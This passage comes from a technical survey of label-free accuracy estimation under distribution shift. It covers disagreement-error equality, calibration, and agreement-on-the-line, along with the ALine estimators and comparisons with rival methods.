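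The disagreement rate does not always equal the error rate, even on familiar data. Among the models in the first section, error was 1.5 times disagreement for ResNet-50 and 2.2 times for BiT on ImageNet, and about 2.3 times for BERT on MNLI. Jiang and colleagues also found a larger deviation on handwritten digits when they trained simple fully connected networks on the whole dataset, but the two rates matched when they cut the training set to 2,000 images.

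### Why calibrated votes make the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues call the match the Generalization Disagreement Equality. A training procedure satisfies it on a given distribution if

expected disagreement between two independently trained models = expected error of one model.

Both sides are averages over all the models that the procedure could produce, so the definition allows individual pairs to deviate.

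Their explanation is calibration. In this account, every possible model casts one vote for the label it predicts. The votes are calibrated if, among the inputs where a label receives a share q of the votes, that label is correct on a share q of them. The vote shares are based on predicted labels, unlike the averaged probabilities in the previous section.

If 80% of the models vote for label A on an input and 20% vote for label B, two randomly chosen models disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the votes are calibrated, A is correct on 80% of the inputs with this split and B is correct on the other 20%. A random model errs with probability 0.2 when A is correct and 0.8 when B is correct, so its average error rate on these inputs is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the same as the disagreement rate.

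On any one of these inputs, the probability of error is either 20% or 80%, never 32%. The equality holds across the group of inputs with the same split, so it can hold over a dataset while failing on each input. It applies to the error rate of a typical model, not that of the majority vote, which errs on only 20% of these inputs.

If the votes are not calibrated, the disagreement is unchanged but the error can differ widely:

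| How often A is correct when it gets 80% of the votes | Disagreement between two random models | Error of a random model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 20% |
| 80% (calibrated) | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 0% | 32% | 80% |

The general proof works for any number of labels. Kirsch and Gal simplified the original derivation, and in their version it needs two quantities:

- S(q) is the share of inputs on which the correct label has a vote share of q.
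- V(q) is the probability that a random model, given a random input, votes for a label whose vote share is q.

If the correct label for an input has vote share q, a random model gets that input wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected error is the sum of (1 − q) × S(q) over all values of q, where S(q) is the fraction of inputs whose correct label has vote share q. If one model votes for a label with vote share q, a second model disagrees with probability 1 − q, so the expected disagreement is the sum of (1 − q) × V(q), where V(q) is the fraction of votes cast for labels with vote share q. If S(q) = V(q) for every q, the expected error equals the expected disagreement.

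Jiang and colleagues call this condition class-aggregated calibration. V(q) equals q times the average number of labels per input that have vote share q, so these labels must be correct a fraction q of the time when all labels are counted together. This is weaker than requiring calibration for each label separately, and it fitted their data better because the calibration curves of single classes were much noisier.

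Real votes are never perfectly calibrated. The class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) measures the deviation:

CACE = Σ |S(q) − V(q)|, summed over q.

Since 1 − q is never more than 1, the gap between expected error and expected disagreement cannot exceed the CACE. If all inputs had the 80/20 split and A were correct on half of them, the CACE would be |0.5 − 0.8| + |0.5 − 0.2| = 0.6, while the gap would be 0.18. Kirsch and Gal showed that the CACE is at most 2.

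The proof holds for any type of model, and the new data may come from a different distribution than the training data. But the votes must be calibrated on the new data, which is a strong requirement. No model votes for a label with vote share 0, so V(0) = 0, and calibration then requires S(0) = 0. This means there can be essentially no inputs that every model gets wrong, which rules out the case where all models have learned the same wrong rule. The condition fails almost completely on the passive sentences in HANS, where the BERT copies erred 99% of the time.

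To test the explanation on familiar data, Jiang and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-18 networks per setting on 10,000 images and used labels to calculate the CACE:

| Dataset | What differed between networks | Error | Disagreement | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.10 |
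| CIFAR-10 | Order of examples | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Data and starting weights | 67.9% | 69.5% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Data | 68.2% | 69.8% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Starting weights | 68.1% | 59.5% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | Order of examples | 67.9% | 58.8% | 0.39 |

On each dataset, the gap between error and disagreement was larger where the CACE was larger, as the theory suggests. But the CACE was three to nine times the gap, so it bounds the gap only loosely.

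The theorem concerns averages over many models, so it does not explain why a single pair usually comes close to the average. Two models give a poor estimate of each label's share of the votes, since that share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the CACE of two-model ensembles on CIFAR-10 was above 0.4. The theorem also does not predict when a training procedure will produce calibrated votes.

Calibration is sufficient for the equality but not necessary. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which label A gets 10% of the votes on half of the inputs and 20% on the other half, so the average disagreement is 25%. If A is correct on 25% of the first half and on none of the second, the votes are miscalibrated in both halves. The error is 30% in the first half and 20% in the second, so the average error is also 25%. A close match between disagreement and error on one dataset is therefore not evidence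 that the votes are calibrated.

### What happened under distribution shift

Jiang and colleagues also tested the equality on PACS, a dataset of seven object classes, each shown in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained five pairs of ResNet-50 networks on each style and tested them on all four. Both networks in a pair saw the same training images. In one version, both also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, with only their last layers differing. The table shows some of the results from this version.

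| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Photos | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Photos | Art | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Photos | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photos | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Sketches | Art | 51.9% | 41.4% |
| Sketches | Photos | 52.0% | 29.1% |

Jiang and colleagues count three clear failures among the twelve combinations with a shift: photos to cartoons, photos to sketches, and sketches to photos. They consider the equality to hold approximately in the other nine, although the gap between the two rates is more than 10 percentage points from sketches to art. From cartoons to art, the rates are almost identical.

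When the pretrained networks were tested on the style they had been trained on, disagreement was slightly higher than error. Under a shift, it was lower than error in eleven of the twelve combinations, which is dangerous because it makes the networks look more accurate than they are. The gap was 46 points for networks trained on photos and tested on cartoons, so two networks gave the same wrong label to at least 46% of the cartoons on average.

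The photo-trained networks also show that disagreement can rank shifts incorrectly. Their disagreement rose from 3% on photos to more than 20% on each of the three other styles, which was enough to reveal that the inputs had changed. But among those three, disagreement was highest on art, where the networks were most accurate, and lowest on cartoons, where they misclassified two thirds of the images. An engineer who used disagreement to decide which style most needed new labels would have wrongly chosen art.

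Jiang and colleagues found that pretrained networks often satisfied the equality better than networks trained from scratch, even though networks that start with the same features might be expected to disagree too rarely. For networks trained from scratch on photos, art or cartoons, the gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate was at least 10 points on every other style, and it reached 54 points when they were trained on photos and tested on sketches.

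### Kirsch and Gal's objection

Kirsch and Gal accept the theorem but argue that it is little use for estimating error on new data. The guarantee depends on the votes being calibrated on those data, and checking this requires labels, with which one could measure the error directly. Calibration on familiar data would help only if it carried over to the new data, so they tested whether it does.

They trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. They started with the images on which the networks disagreed least, then added images with more disagreement in steps. For CINIC-10, the first group contained 50,000 images and each step after that added about 10,000. At every step they recalculated the CACE and two other measures of calibration error.

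All three measures got worse as more contested images were added, on both test sets, and were worse overall on CINIC-10. Kirsch and Gal saw the same pattern on ImageNet and PACS. For PACS, they fitted only the last layer of pretrained networks to the photos and tested on the other three styles together. The bound is therefore loosest when disagreement is high, which is when an error estimate is most needed.

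One result from their experiments also favoured the method. As they added more contested images, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off instead of growing with the calibration error. Test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a roughly constant offset. Kirsch and Gal take this as a real regularity in how ensembles behave, but one that the calibration measures do not explain.

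A further criticism is that the theorem does not need two models. If a single network gives A a probability of 80% and B a probability of 20%, two labels drawn at random from those probabilities differ with probability 0.32. If the network's probabilities are calibrated in the same sense, this figure, averaged over inputs, equals the error of labels drawn this way. The quantity that Jiang and colleagues call disagreement is then the error implied by a model's own probabilities. They make the same point about single networks in a remark.

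In practice, the second model is useful because individual networks are usually overconfident, and the votes of several tend to be better calibrated. If the models output probabilities, averaging those may work better than counting votes. In Kirsch and Gal's experiment, an ensemble was better calibrated when it averaged its members' probabilities than when it counted their votes.

Garg and colleagues estimated error from confidence alone. Their method finds the confidence threshold below which the share of familiar inputs equals the known error rate. The estimated error is the share of new inputs below that threshold. These estimates were more accurate than those from pairwise disagreement, but they also got worse as the shift grew.

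After reading a preprint of the critique, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to the final version of their paper. They say that unless calibration is known to hold in a setting, checking it requires labelled test data, which would defeat the method's purpose. They add that calibration can apparently be assumed on in-distribution data. That is plausible for the small image datasets they studied, but the ImageNet and MNLI ratios above show that disagreement can be well below error even on in-distribution data.

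The near-straight line in Kirsch and Gal's results suggests a weaker assumption, that error and disagreement are related in a regular way without being equal. Agreement-on-the-line, Baek and colleagues' finding from the first section, uses such a relation across many models.

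## Agreement-on-the-line: estimating accuracy on new data without labels

If agreement and accuracy fall together in a regular way when the data shift, we can estimate the drop in accuracy from the drop in agreement. Baek and colleagues found such a relation by comparing many networks. Their result builds on an earlier finding about accuracy alone.

### Accuracy-on-the-line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on one dataset and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted dataset against its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. They did this for a wide range of shifts, using more than 3,000 models in all. On many of the shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

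The line generally runs below the diagonal, because models lose accuracy on the new data. All the models fall close to the same line, so a model's ID accuracy nearly determines its OOD accuracy. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set built with nearly the same procedure as the original, the line had an R² of 0.995. The R² was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2, a similar remake, and 0.984 for 162 models on fMoW-WILDS, whose new satellite images are from later years than the training images. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. Older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as neural networks.

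The points line up best on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1 and 97.7% has a probit of 2, so the step from 84.1% to 97.7% counts as much as the step from 50% to 84.1%. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so a straight line in raw percentages can hold only over a limited range, while probits have no upper or lower limit. The relation is

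Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b,

where the slope a and the intercept b depend on the shift.

Some shifts have no such line. In Camelyon17-WILDS, the task is to detect whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and the OOD samples come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new hospital. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. The line was also weak or missing for some artificial corruptions, such as Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images.

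When accuracy-on-the-line holds, it helps with choosing a model, because the model with the best ID accuracy is probably also the best on the new data. But it can't be used to estimate that model's accuracy on the new data without labels, because fitting the line requires them.

### The same line for agreement

Baek and colleagues drew the same plot with agreement in place of accuracy. Each point is now a pair of networks, placed by how often the two agree on ID data and how often they agree on OOD data. They studied more than 20 shifts and described eight in detail, using at least 150 networks for seven of these and 50 for ImageNetV2. They report three properties:

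1. Where ID and OOD accuracy have a strong linear relation (an R² of at least 0.95), ID and OOD agreement do too.
2. In those cases the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. Where the relation for accuracy is weak (an R² of at most 0.75), the relation for agreement is weak as well.

The table gives the fitted lines on the probit scale. CIFAR-10.2 is another remake of CIFAR-10, Fog and Snow are artificial corruptions, and iWildCam-WILDS contains wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations.

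| Shift | Slope: accuracy | Slope: agreement | Intercept: accuracy | Intercept: agreement | R²: accuracy | R²: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 Fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
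| CIFAR-10 Snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| fMoW-WILDS | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

To test whether the agreement and accuracy slopes match, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models for each of the first six shifts and compared the slopes in each subset. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only on CIFAR-10.2. Subsets of ten models give fairly wide intervals, so this test would miss a small mismatch. The agreement slope is slightly higher than the accuracy slope on all six shifts, so estimates based on agreement understate the drop in accuracy a little for accurate models.

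The match does not follow from the previous section's equality of disagreement and error, which concerns copies of one network trained in the same way. Agreement-on-the-line also covers pairs with different architectures and pairs of inaccurate models, whose agreement often differs from their accuracy. The match seems to depend on the type of model. Random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods often had their own agreement line on CIFAR-10 Fog, but its slope and intercept differed from those of the accuracy line.

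### From the agreement line to an accuracy estimate

The simpler of Baek and colleagues' two estimators, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the ID data and on the unlabelled new data.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a straight line, which gives a slope and an intercept.
4. Apply that slope and intercept to the probit of each model's ID accuracy and convert the result back to a percentage.

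For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (a probit of 1.645), the agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, an estimated accuracy of 88.6%. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 87.9%. For a model with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the two lines give 69.7% and 68.9%. On CIFAR-10.2, where the slopes of the two lines differ more, the agreement line gives 87.6% for the 95% model and the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

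ALine-S uses the agreement rates only to find the line. The second estimator, ALine-D, also uses how much each particular model agrees with the others. If a pair's accuracies and its agreement lie on the same line, the intercept cancels out and, with every quantity in probits,

average OOD accuracy = OOD agreement + a × (average ID accuracy − ID agreement).

The term in brackets is the gap between accuracy and agreement on familiar data. ALine-D assumes that this gap carries over to the new data, scaled by the slope. The previous section's method in effect assumes that the gap is zero.

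Suppose two models have ID accuracies of 95% and 93%, and agree on 92% of the ID data and 86% of CIFAR-10.1. ALine-D gives an average OOD probit of 1.213, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.7%. ALine-S would give about 87.1%. The estimates differ because the fitted line predicts 84.1% OOD agreement from the pair's ID agreement, which is lower than the observed 86%. ALine-D treats the extra agreement as a sign of higher accuracy. It could equally come from shared errors that are more common on the new data, and which explanation is right cannot be determined from unlabelled data.

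Each pair of models gives one equation with two unknowns, their OOD accuracies, so two models are not enough to find either accuracy. Three models give three equations for three unknowns. If the average accuracies in probits are 1.2 for models A and B, 1.1 for A and C, and 0.9 for B and C, the only solution is 1.4 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.8 for C, which correspond to accuracies of 91.9%, 84.1% and 78.8%. Ten models give 45 equations for ten unknowns, and ALine-D takes the solution with the smallest total squared error.

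### Accuracy against rival estimators

Baek and colleagues compared their estimators with three that use a single model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it assigns to its predictions. Average confidence estimates accuracy as the mean, across inputs, of the model's highest probability. DOC (difference of confidences) starts from the known ID accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence. If a model has 95% ID accuracy and its average confidence falls from 97% on ID data to 93% on new data, average confidence estimates 93% and DOC estimates 91%. ATC is the thresholding method of Garg and colleagues from the previous section. Baek and colleagues also compared against plain agreement, which assumes that a pair of models' accuracy equals their agreement rate.

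The table gives each estimator's mean absolute error in predicting OOD accuracy, in percentage points. Saturate is another artificial corruption, and RxRx1-WILDS contains microscope images of cells from new experimental batches.

| Shift | Average confidence | DOC | ATC | Plain agreement | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.51 | 3.87 | 1.21 | 5.98 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 8.23 | 7.64 | 4.35 | 5.42 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
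| ImageNetV2 | 66.2 | 11.50 | 1.14 | 6.70 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10 Fog | 4.47 | 3.93 | 1.78 | 3.47 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 Snow | 5.94 | 5.49 | 1.31 | 2.57 | 1.97 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10 Saturate | 2.03 | 1.51 | 0.69 | 4.14 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| fMoW-WILDS | 2.89 | 2.60 | 1.53 | 8.99 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| RxRx1-WILDS | 2.46 | 0.75 | 2.97 | 8.69 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 13.30 | 13.57 | 11.93 | 6.79 | 8.31 | 5.47 |
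| iWildCam-WILDS | 4.46 | 5.02 | 12.12 | 7.35 | 6.01 | 4.95 |

(The figure of 66.2 for average confidence on ImageNetV2 is so far from the rest that it may be a misprint.)

ALine-D had the lowest error on six of the eight shifts where agreement lies on a line. ATC was clearly better on ImageNetV2 and matched ALine-D on Snow. ALine-D's lead over ATC was often only a few tenths of a point, so the averages alone would hardly justify using several models. The stronger argument for ALine-D is that it did equally well for accurate and inaccurate models, whereas ATC generally misjudged models with low OOD accuracy, which developers most need to identify.

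On the satellite images, plain agreement misestimated accuracy by 9 points and ALine-D by 1.3, although both use the same agreement counts. ALine-D does better because it compares agreement on new data with agreement on familiar data instead of treating agreement as accuracy.

On the last two shifts, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement lies on a line, and ALine-D was off by about 5 points. On Camelyon17 this was still less than half of ATC's error. Baek and colleagues conclude that ALine-D beats earlier methods even without a line, but on iWildCam average confidence did slightly better. They could not explain why ALine-D does this well when there is no line.

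### A check that needs no labels

Users usually cannot test the assumption behind a label-free estimator, but they can test part of ALine's by plotting the agreement rates and checking whether they lie on a line. In the first table, the R² for agreement is at least 0.97 on the first six shifts, 0.42 on iWildCam and 0.23 on Camelyon17, so this check identifies the two shifts with unreliable estimates. It also shows whether ID accuracy is a sound way to choose a model.

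Baek and colleagues chose the cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.75 only to sort these eight shifts into strong and weak cases. Across their other shifts, the gap between the two lines shrank gradually as the R² rose, so an R² of 0.9, for example, is not enough to decide whether the lines match.

The check also cannot confirm that the agreement line and the accuracy line are the same. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement rates lie almost exactly on a line (R² = 0.996), but ALine-D was still off by about 4 points. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), a follow-up that shares authors with the original paper, reports a worse case, using many simple classifiers trained on the fixed features of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. When the classifiers differed only in the order of their training examples, their agreement still followed a clear line. But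 they agreed almost as often on corrupted images as on clean ones, so the line ran close to the diagonal, which implies that accuracy has barely fallen. ALine-D's estimates for corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by 37% of the true accuracy on average, compared with 15% when the classifiers started from different random weights.

When networks fail the linearity check, adapting them to the unlabelled new data can make the method usable. Kim, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023). On Camelyon17, adaptation raised the R² for agreement from 0.15 to 0.97 and for accuracy from 0.33 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, it cut the ALine estimate's error from 12.0 to 2.3 points. The estimates then apply to the adapted networks, not the original ones.

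### One training run instead of many

Few developers have 150 networks for the same task, but Baek and colleagues got good estimates with fewer than 15 on the three shifts where they varied the number. They also tried using checkpoints from a single training run, which takes less computation than training many networks. They recorded the predictions of a ResNet-18 every five epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, and those of a ResNet-50 after every epoch on ImageNet. Agreement between pairs of checkpoints followed nearly the same line as the checkpoints' accuracy.

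ALine-D then estimated the checkpoints' accuracy with an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 1.11 and 2.06 points for independently trained networks. Relying on one run therefore nearly doubled the error. This is a small drawback for a developer who controls the training run, but a hospital that buys a finished classifier has no checkpoints and would need other models for the same task.

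### How the method compares with newer estimators

The 2024 follow-up also compared the ALine estimators with the same alternative methods on CLIP-based image classifiers and on language models fine-tuned to classify text or answer questions. It measured error relative to the true score, so an estimate of 55% for a model with 50% accuracy counts as a 10% error. ALine-S or ALine-D had the lowest error on 13 of 16 shifts or groups of shifts. For classifiers trained on other styles of image and tested on product photographs, the error was 15% for ALine-D and 84% for ATC. ATC had the lowest error on ImageNetV2 (3.0% against 8.4%) and on one of the question-answering shifts, and DOC had the lowest on corrupted ImageNet images. The comparison included only shifts where the R² for agreement was above 0.95, so its results describe only such shifts. A user could apply the same filter.

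*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison that is less favourable to ALine. It evaluated 36 image classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and 39 vision-language models such as CLIP. The vision-language models often did better on shifted images than classifiers with the same or higher ImageNet accuracy, so the two families do not share one accuracy line. Both ALine estimators assume a single line for all the models in the set. The paper proposes a different predictor, which measures how far a model's wrong answers on familiar images are from the right ones in a hierarchy of concepts. Confusing an ostrich with a crane counts as a smaller mistake than confusing it with a lion. This measure predicted accuracy more robustly than ALine on four of the five shifted test sets. The result is a reason not to pool models with very different training data when using ALine,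 but it is not evidence against ALine within one family.

Several recent comparisons of label-free estimators omit ALine. *ALSA* (2025), which estimates accuracy from a model's raw outputs, compares its method only with confidence-based ones on image and language data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also compares its method only with confidence-based ones. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compares scores based on confidence, scores based on how evenly the predictions spread over the classes, and scores that combine the two. The combined scores generally did best. A likely reason for omitting ALine is that it needs at least three models, while the methods compared need only the finished model.

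*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a current head-to-head test. It cites agreement-on-the-line but tests only plain disagreement between two networks, along with confidence-based methods, on 18 test settings. Plain disagreement came last, with an average error of 14.9 points. ATC was off by 8.5 points and COTT, the best earlier method, by 6.7. COTT measures how much the predicted probabilities on new data would have to change to match the label frequencies in the training data. Plain disagreement's poor result is weak evidence about ALine, because ALine-D beat plain disagreement by a wide margin in Baek and colleagues' tests. The two sets of tests used different models and shifts, so their results can't be used to rank ALine against COTT.

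Li and colleagues also found that comparing a classifier with an outside model gave better estimates than comparing two networks with the same training. Counting how often the two networks disagreed gave an average error of 14.9 points. The error fell to 10.3 points when the classifier was compared with CLIP, which had not been trained on the task, and to 9.2 with SigLIP, a similar model. Their full method blends the classifier's probabilities with CLIP's before comparing and reduces the error to 6.5 points. Not all of that gain comes from CLIP, because the same procedure with random probabilities in CLIP's place had an average error of 8.1 points.

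Confidence-based methods remain unreliable on some natural shifts. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), ATC's estimates were off by an average of 36 points on one group of these shifts, and a version that treats each class separately was off by about 27. A developer with several similar networks can therefore still benefit from ALine as a second estimate, provided that the networks' agreement lies on a line. A developer with only one finished model can use either a confidence-based method or a comparison with an outside model such as CLIP.

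## Why agreement and accuracy follow the same line, and where they stop doing so

The ALine estimators work only if the agreement line and the accuracy line coincide. Several papers have tried to explain why the lines often coincide, and the conditions they found also help to explain the cases where the lines differ.

### Why accuracies line up

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) tested classifiers on a newly built version of the CIFAR-10 test set. It offers a simple account in which the original and new test sets both mix easy and hard images, but in different proportions.

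Suppose that every classifier's error rate is four times as high on hard images as on easy ones, and that hard images make up 10% of the old test set and 30% of the new one. A classifier that gets 2% of easy images wrong then gets 2.6% of the old set and 3.8% of the new set wrong. A classifier that gets 10% of easy images wrong gets 13% and 19% wrong. The new error is always 1.46 times the old error, so plotting one against the other puts all classifiers on a straight line. The 2018 paper presents this mixture of easy and hard images as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

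In this mixture, agreement would follow the same line as accuracy if pairs of classifiers also disagreed four times as often on hard images as on easy ones, because their disagreement would then grow by the same factor as their error, 1.46. If they shared many of their mistakes on hard images and disagreed only twice as often there, disagreement would grow by a factor of 1.18, and an analyst who relied on agreement would overestimate accuracy.

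Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, replaced the easy and hard images with a condition they could check, which is that the less accurate model of a pair is rarely right where the more accurate one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, the less accurate model did so on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of pairs.

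If a less accurate model never got an image right that a more accurate model got wrong, the models would differ only in how far each gets along a common ranking of images from easy to hard. A 70% model would get everything right that a 60% model does, plus another 10% of the images. The models' accuracies before and after the shift stay close to a line if the shift doesn't change the sizes of these extra groups of images too unevenly. According to the limits that Mania and Sra fitted to the data, a group that makes up 10% of ImageNet could make up anywhere from about 6.4% to 14.6% of ImageNetV2.

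They show with invented cases that neither condition is enough alone. Three perfectly ranked models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can score 50%, 90% and 90% after a large enough shift, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line between the other two. If three models with the same accuracies make their mistakes independently, a shift no larger than the one to ImageNetV2 can move the middle one 16 points off the line. If the models were perfectly ranked, a shift of that size could move it by at most 5.5 points.

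The agreement and accuracy lines would not match, however, if models were perfectly ranked, with the stronger model right wherever the weaker one is. In a two-label task, two such models disagree on a share of inputs equal to the gap between their accuracies. If the shift lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 78% and the other's from 80% to 66%, they disagree on 10% of the familiar inputs and 12% of the new ones, so their agreement falls only from 90% to 88%. The agreement line then has the same slope as the accuracy line but lies ten points above it, and using it to estimate the stronger model's accuracy on the new data would give 88% instead of 78%. For the lines to coincide, the models must also make enough mistakes that they don't share.

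### A solvable model with equal slopes and different intercepts

In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) found that the lines for disagreement and error had equal slopes but different intercepts in a model they could solve mathematically. They studied random-features regression, in which a two-layer network keeps its random starting weights in the first layer and learns only the second. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the target is a number that depends linearly on the input, plus noise. The shift changes the inputs' covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Disagreement is the average squared difference between two networks' outputs, and error is the average squared difference between one network's output and the target.

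They define three kinds of disagreement, according to what the two networks share. The table gives their results for networks with more first-layer units than training examples and no penalty on large weights.

| Kind of disagreement | What the two networks share | Disagreement on familiar against new data |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neither training examples nor first-layer weights | Exact line |
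| Shared-sample | Training examples | Exact line through zero |
| Shared-weight | First-layer weights | No line |

The line arises because the networks along it differ only in their number of first-layer units. For independent and shared-sample disagreement, this number enters the formula through a single factor g, so that

disagreement = c × g + k,

where c and k take one pair of values on familiar data and another on new data. Eliminating g leaves a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two values of c. With shared first-layer weights, two separate terms depend on the number of units, and no single line fits. The line also disappears when the network has fewer units than training examples. A penalty on large weights leaves an approximate line.

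The error line has the same slope, but its intercept depends on how noisy the labels are, which cannot be measured from unlabelled data. From the slope alone, an analyst could work out the difference between two such networks' errors after the shift, but not the size of either error. The shared-sample line shows how far the intercepts can differ, because two networks trained on the same examples approach identical outputs as the first layer grows without limit, although both still make errors. This resembles the shrinking disagreement of wide networks in Fellaji and Pennerath's experiments.

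### How similar the models can be

For neural network classifiers, the agreement and accuracy lines often have the same intercept as well as the same slope, which Lee and colleagues' model does not explain. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) returned to classification in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* and found conditions under which both match.

In their setting, the two classes are normally distributed clouds of points, and a linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The probit of its accuracy is the distance from the boundary to the centre of a cloud, divided by the cloud's spread in that direction. Miller and colleagues had already shown that if the shift only stretches or shrinks the clouds, or moves their centres closer together or further apart along the line between them, every linear classifier's probit is multiplied by the same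 number m. If the spread doubles, m is 0.5, and a classifier with 97.7% accuracy (a probit of 2) drops to 84.1% (a probit of 1).

Agreement also depends on what Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter call the similarity score, the correlation between the two classifiers' outputs within a class. It is 1 for identical classifiers and 0 for classifiers that make their mistakes independently. The table shows the results of their formula for pairs in which both classifiers score 97.7% on familiar data and 84.1% on new data. The last column gives an estimate of accuracy on the new data, assuming that the probit of accuracy shrinks by the same factor as the probit of agreement.

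| Similarity score | Agreement, familiar data | Agreement, new data | Estimated accuracy, new data (true value 84.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.6 | 96.5% | 82.8% | 85.1% |
| 0.9 | 98.1% | 91.4% | 90.5% |

The estimate is accurate only for the middle pair. Classifiers that are too similar agree too often on the new data, so the estimate overstates their accuracy. According to the approximate formula that Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter fitted to their numerical results, pairs like these stay close to the line if their similarity score is between about 0.52 and 0.70. Larger shifts require less similar classifiers. If the shift cuts the probits to a fifth instead of a half, the range narrows to between 0.28 and 0.32.

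To explain why trained classifiers should fall inside such a range, the paper represents a partly trained classifier as a blend of the best possible classifier and a random direction left over from its starting weights. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so two classifiers resemble each other only through the part they share with the best one. If the best classifier is very accurate, a mediocre classifier contains little of it, and two mediocre classifiers differ by the right amount. If the data vary mainly along a few directions, the random parts overlap by chance, and both similarity scores and agreement rates scatter.

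Results from real networks fit this account. In the paper, linear classifiers were trained on the features of a CLIP model and tested on 19 artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10. On six of these, accuracy stayed closer to its line than agreement did. With Gaussian noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement, while with fog both were 0.99. The features varied along fewer directions on the six corruptions than on the others, and agreement was weakest where accuracy fell most. A user who checked the agreement line on these shifts would have wrongly doubted that accuracy followed its line, which is less harmful than missing a real failure.

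The paper also argues that agreement is never on the line when accuracy is off it. It proves a lower bound on one component of agreement's deviation from the line. If the best classifier has 97.7% accuracy, the classifier furthest from the accuracy line has 84.1% accuracy, and m is 0.5, this component is at least 61% as large as that classifier's deviation.

This argument has two gaps. First, the other components could partly cancel the bounded one. Second, the paper measures how far agreement deviates from the accuracy line, and a user without labels does not have that line. Agreement could fit some other line well and still pass the user's check.

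### Changes in the correct label

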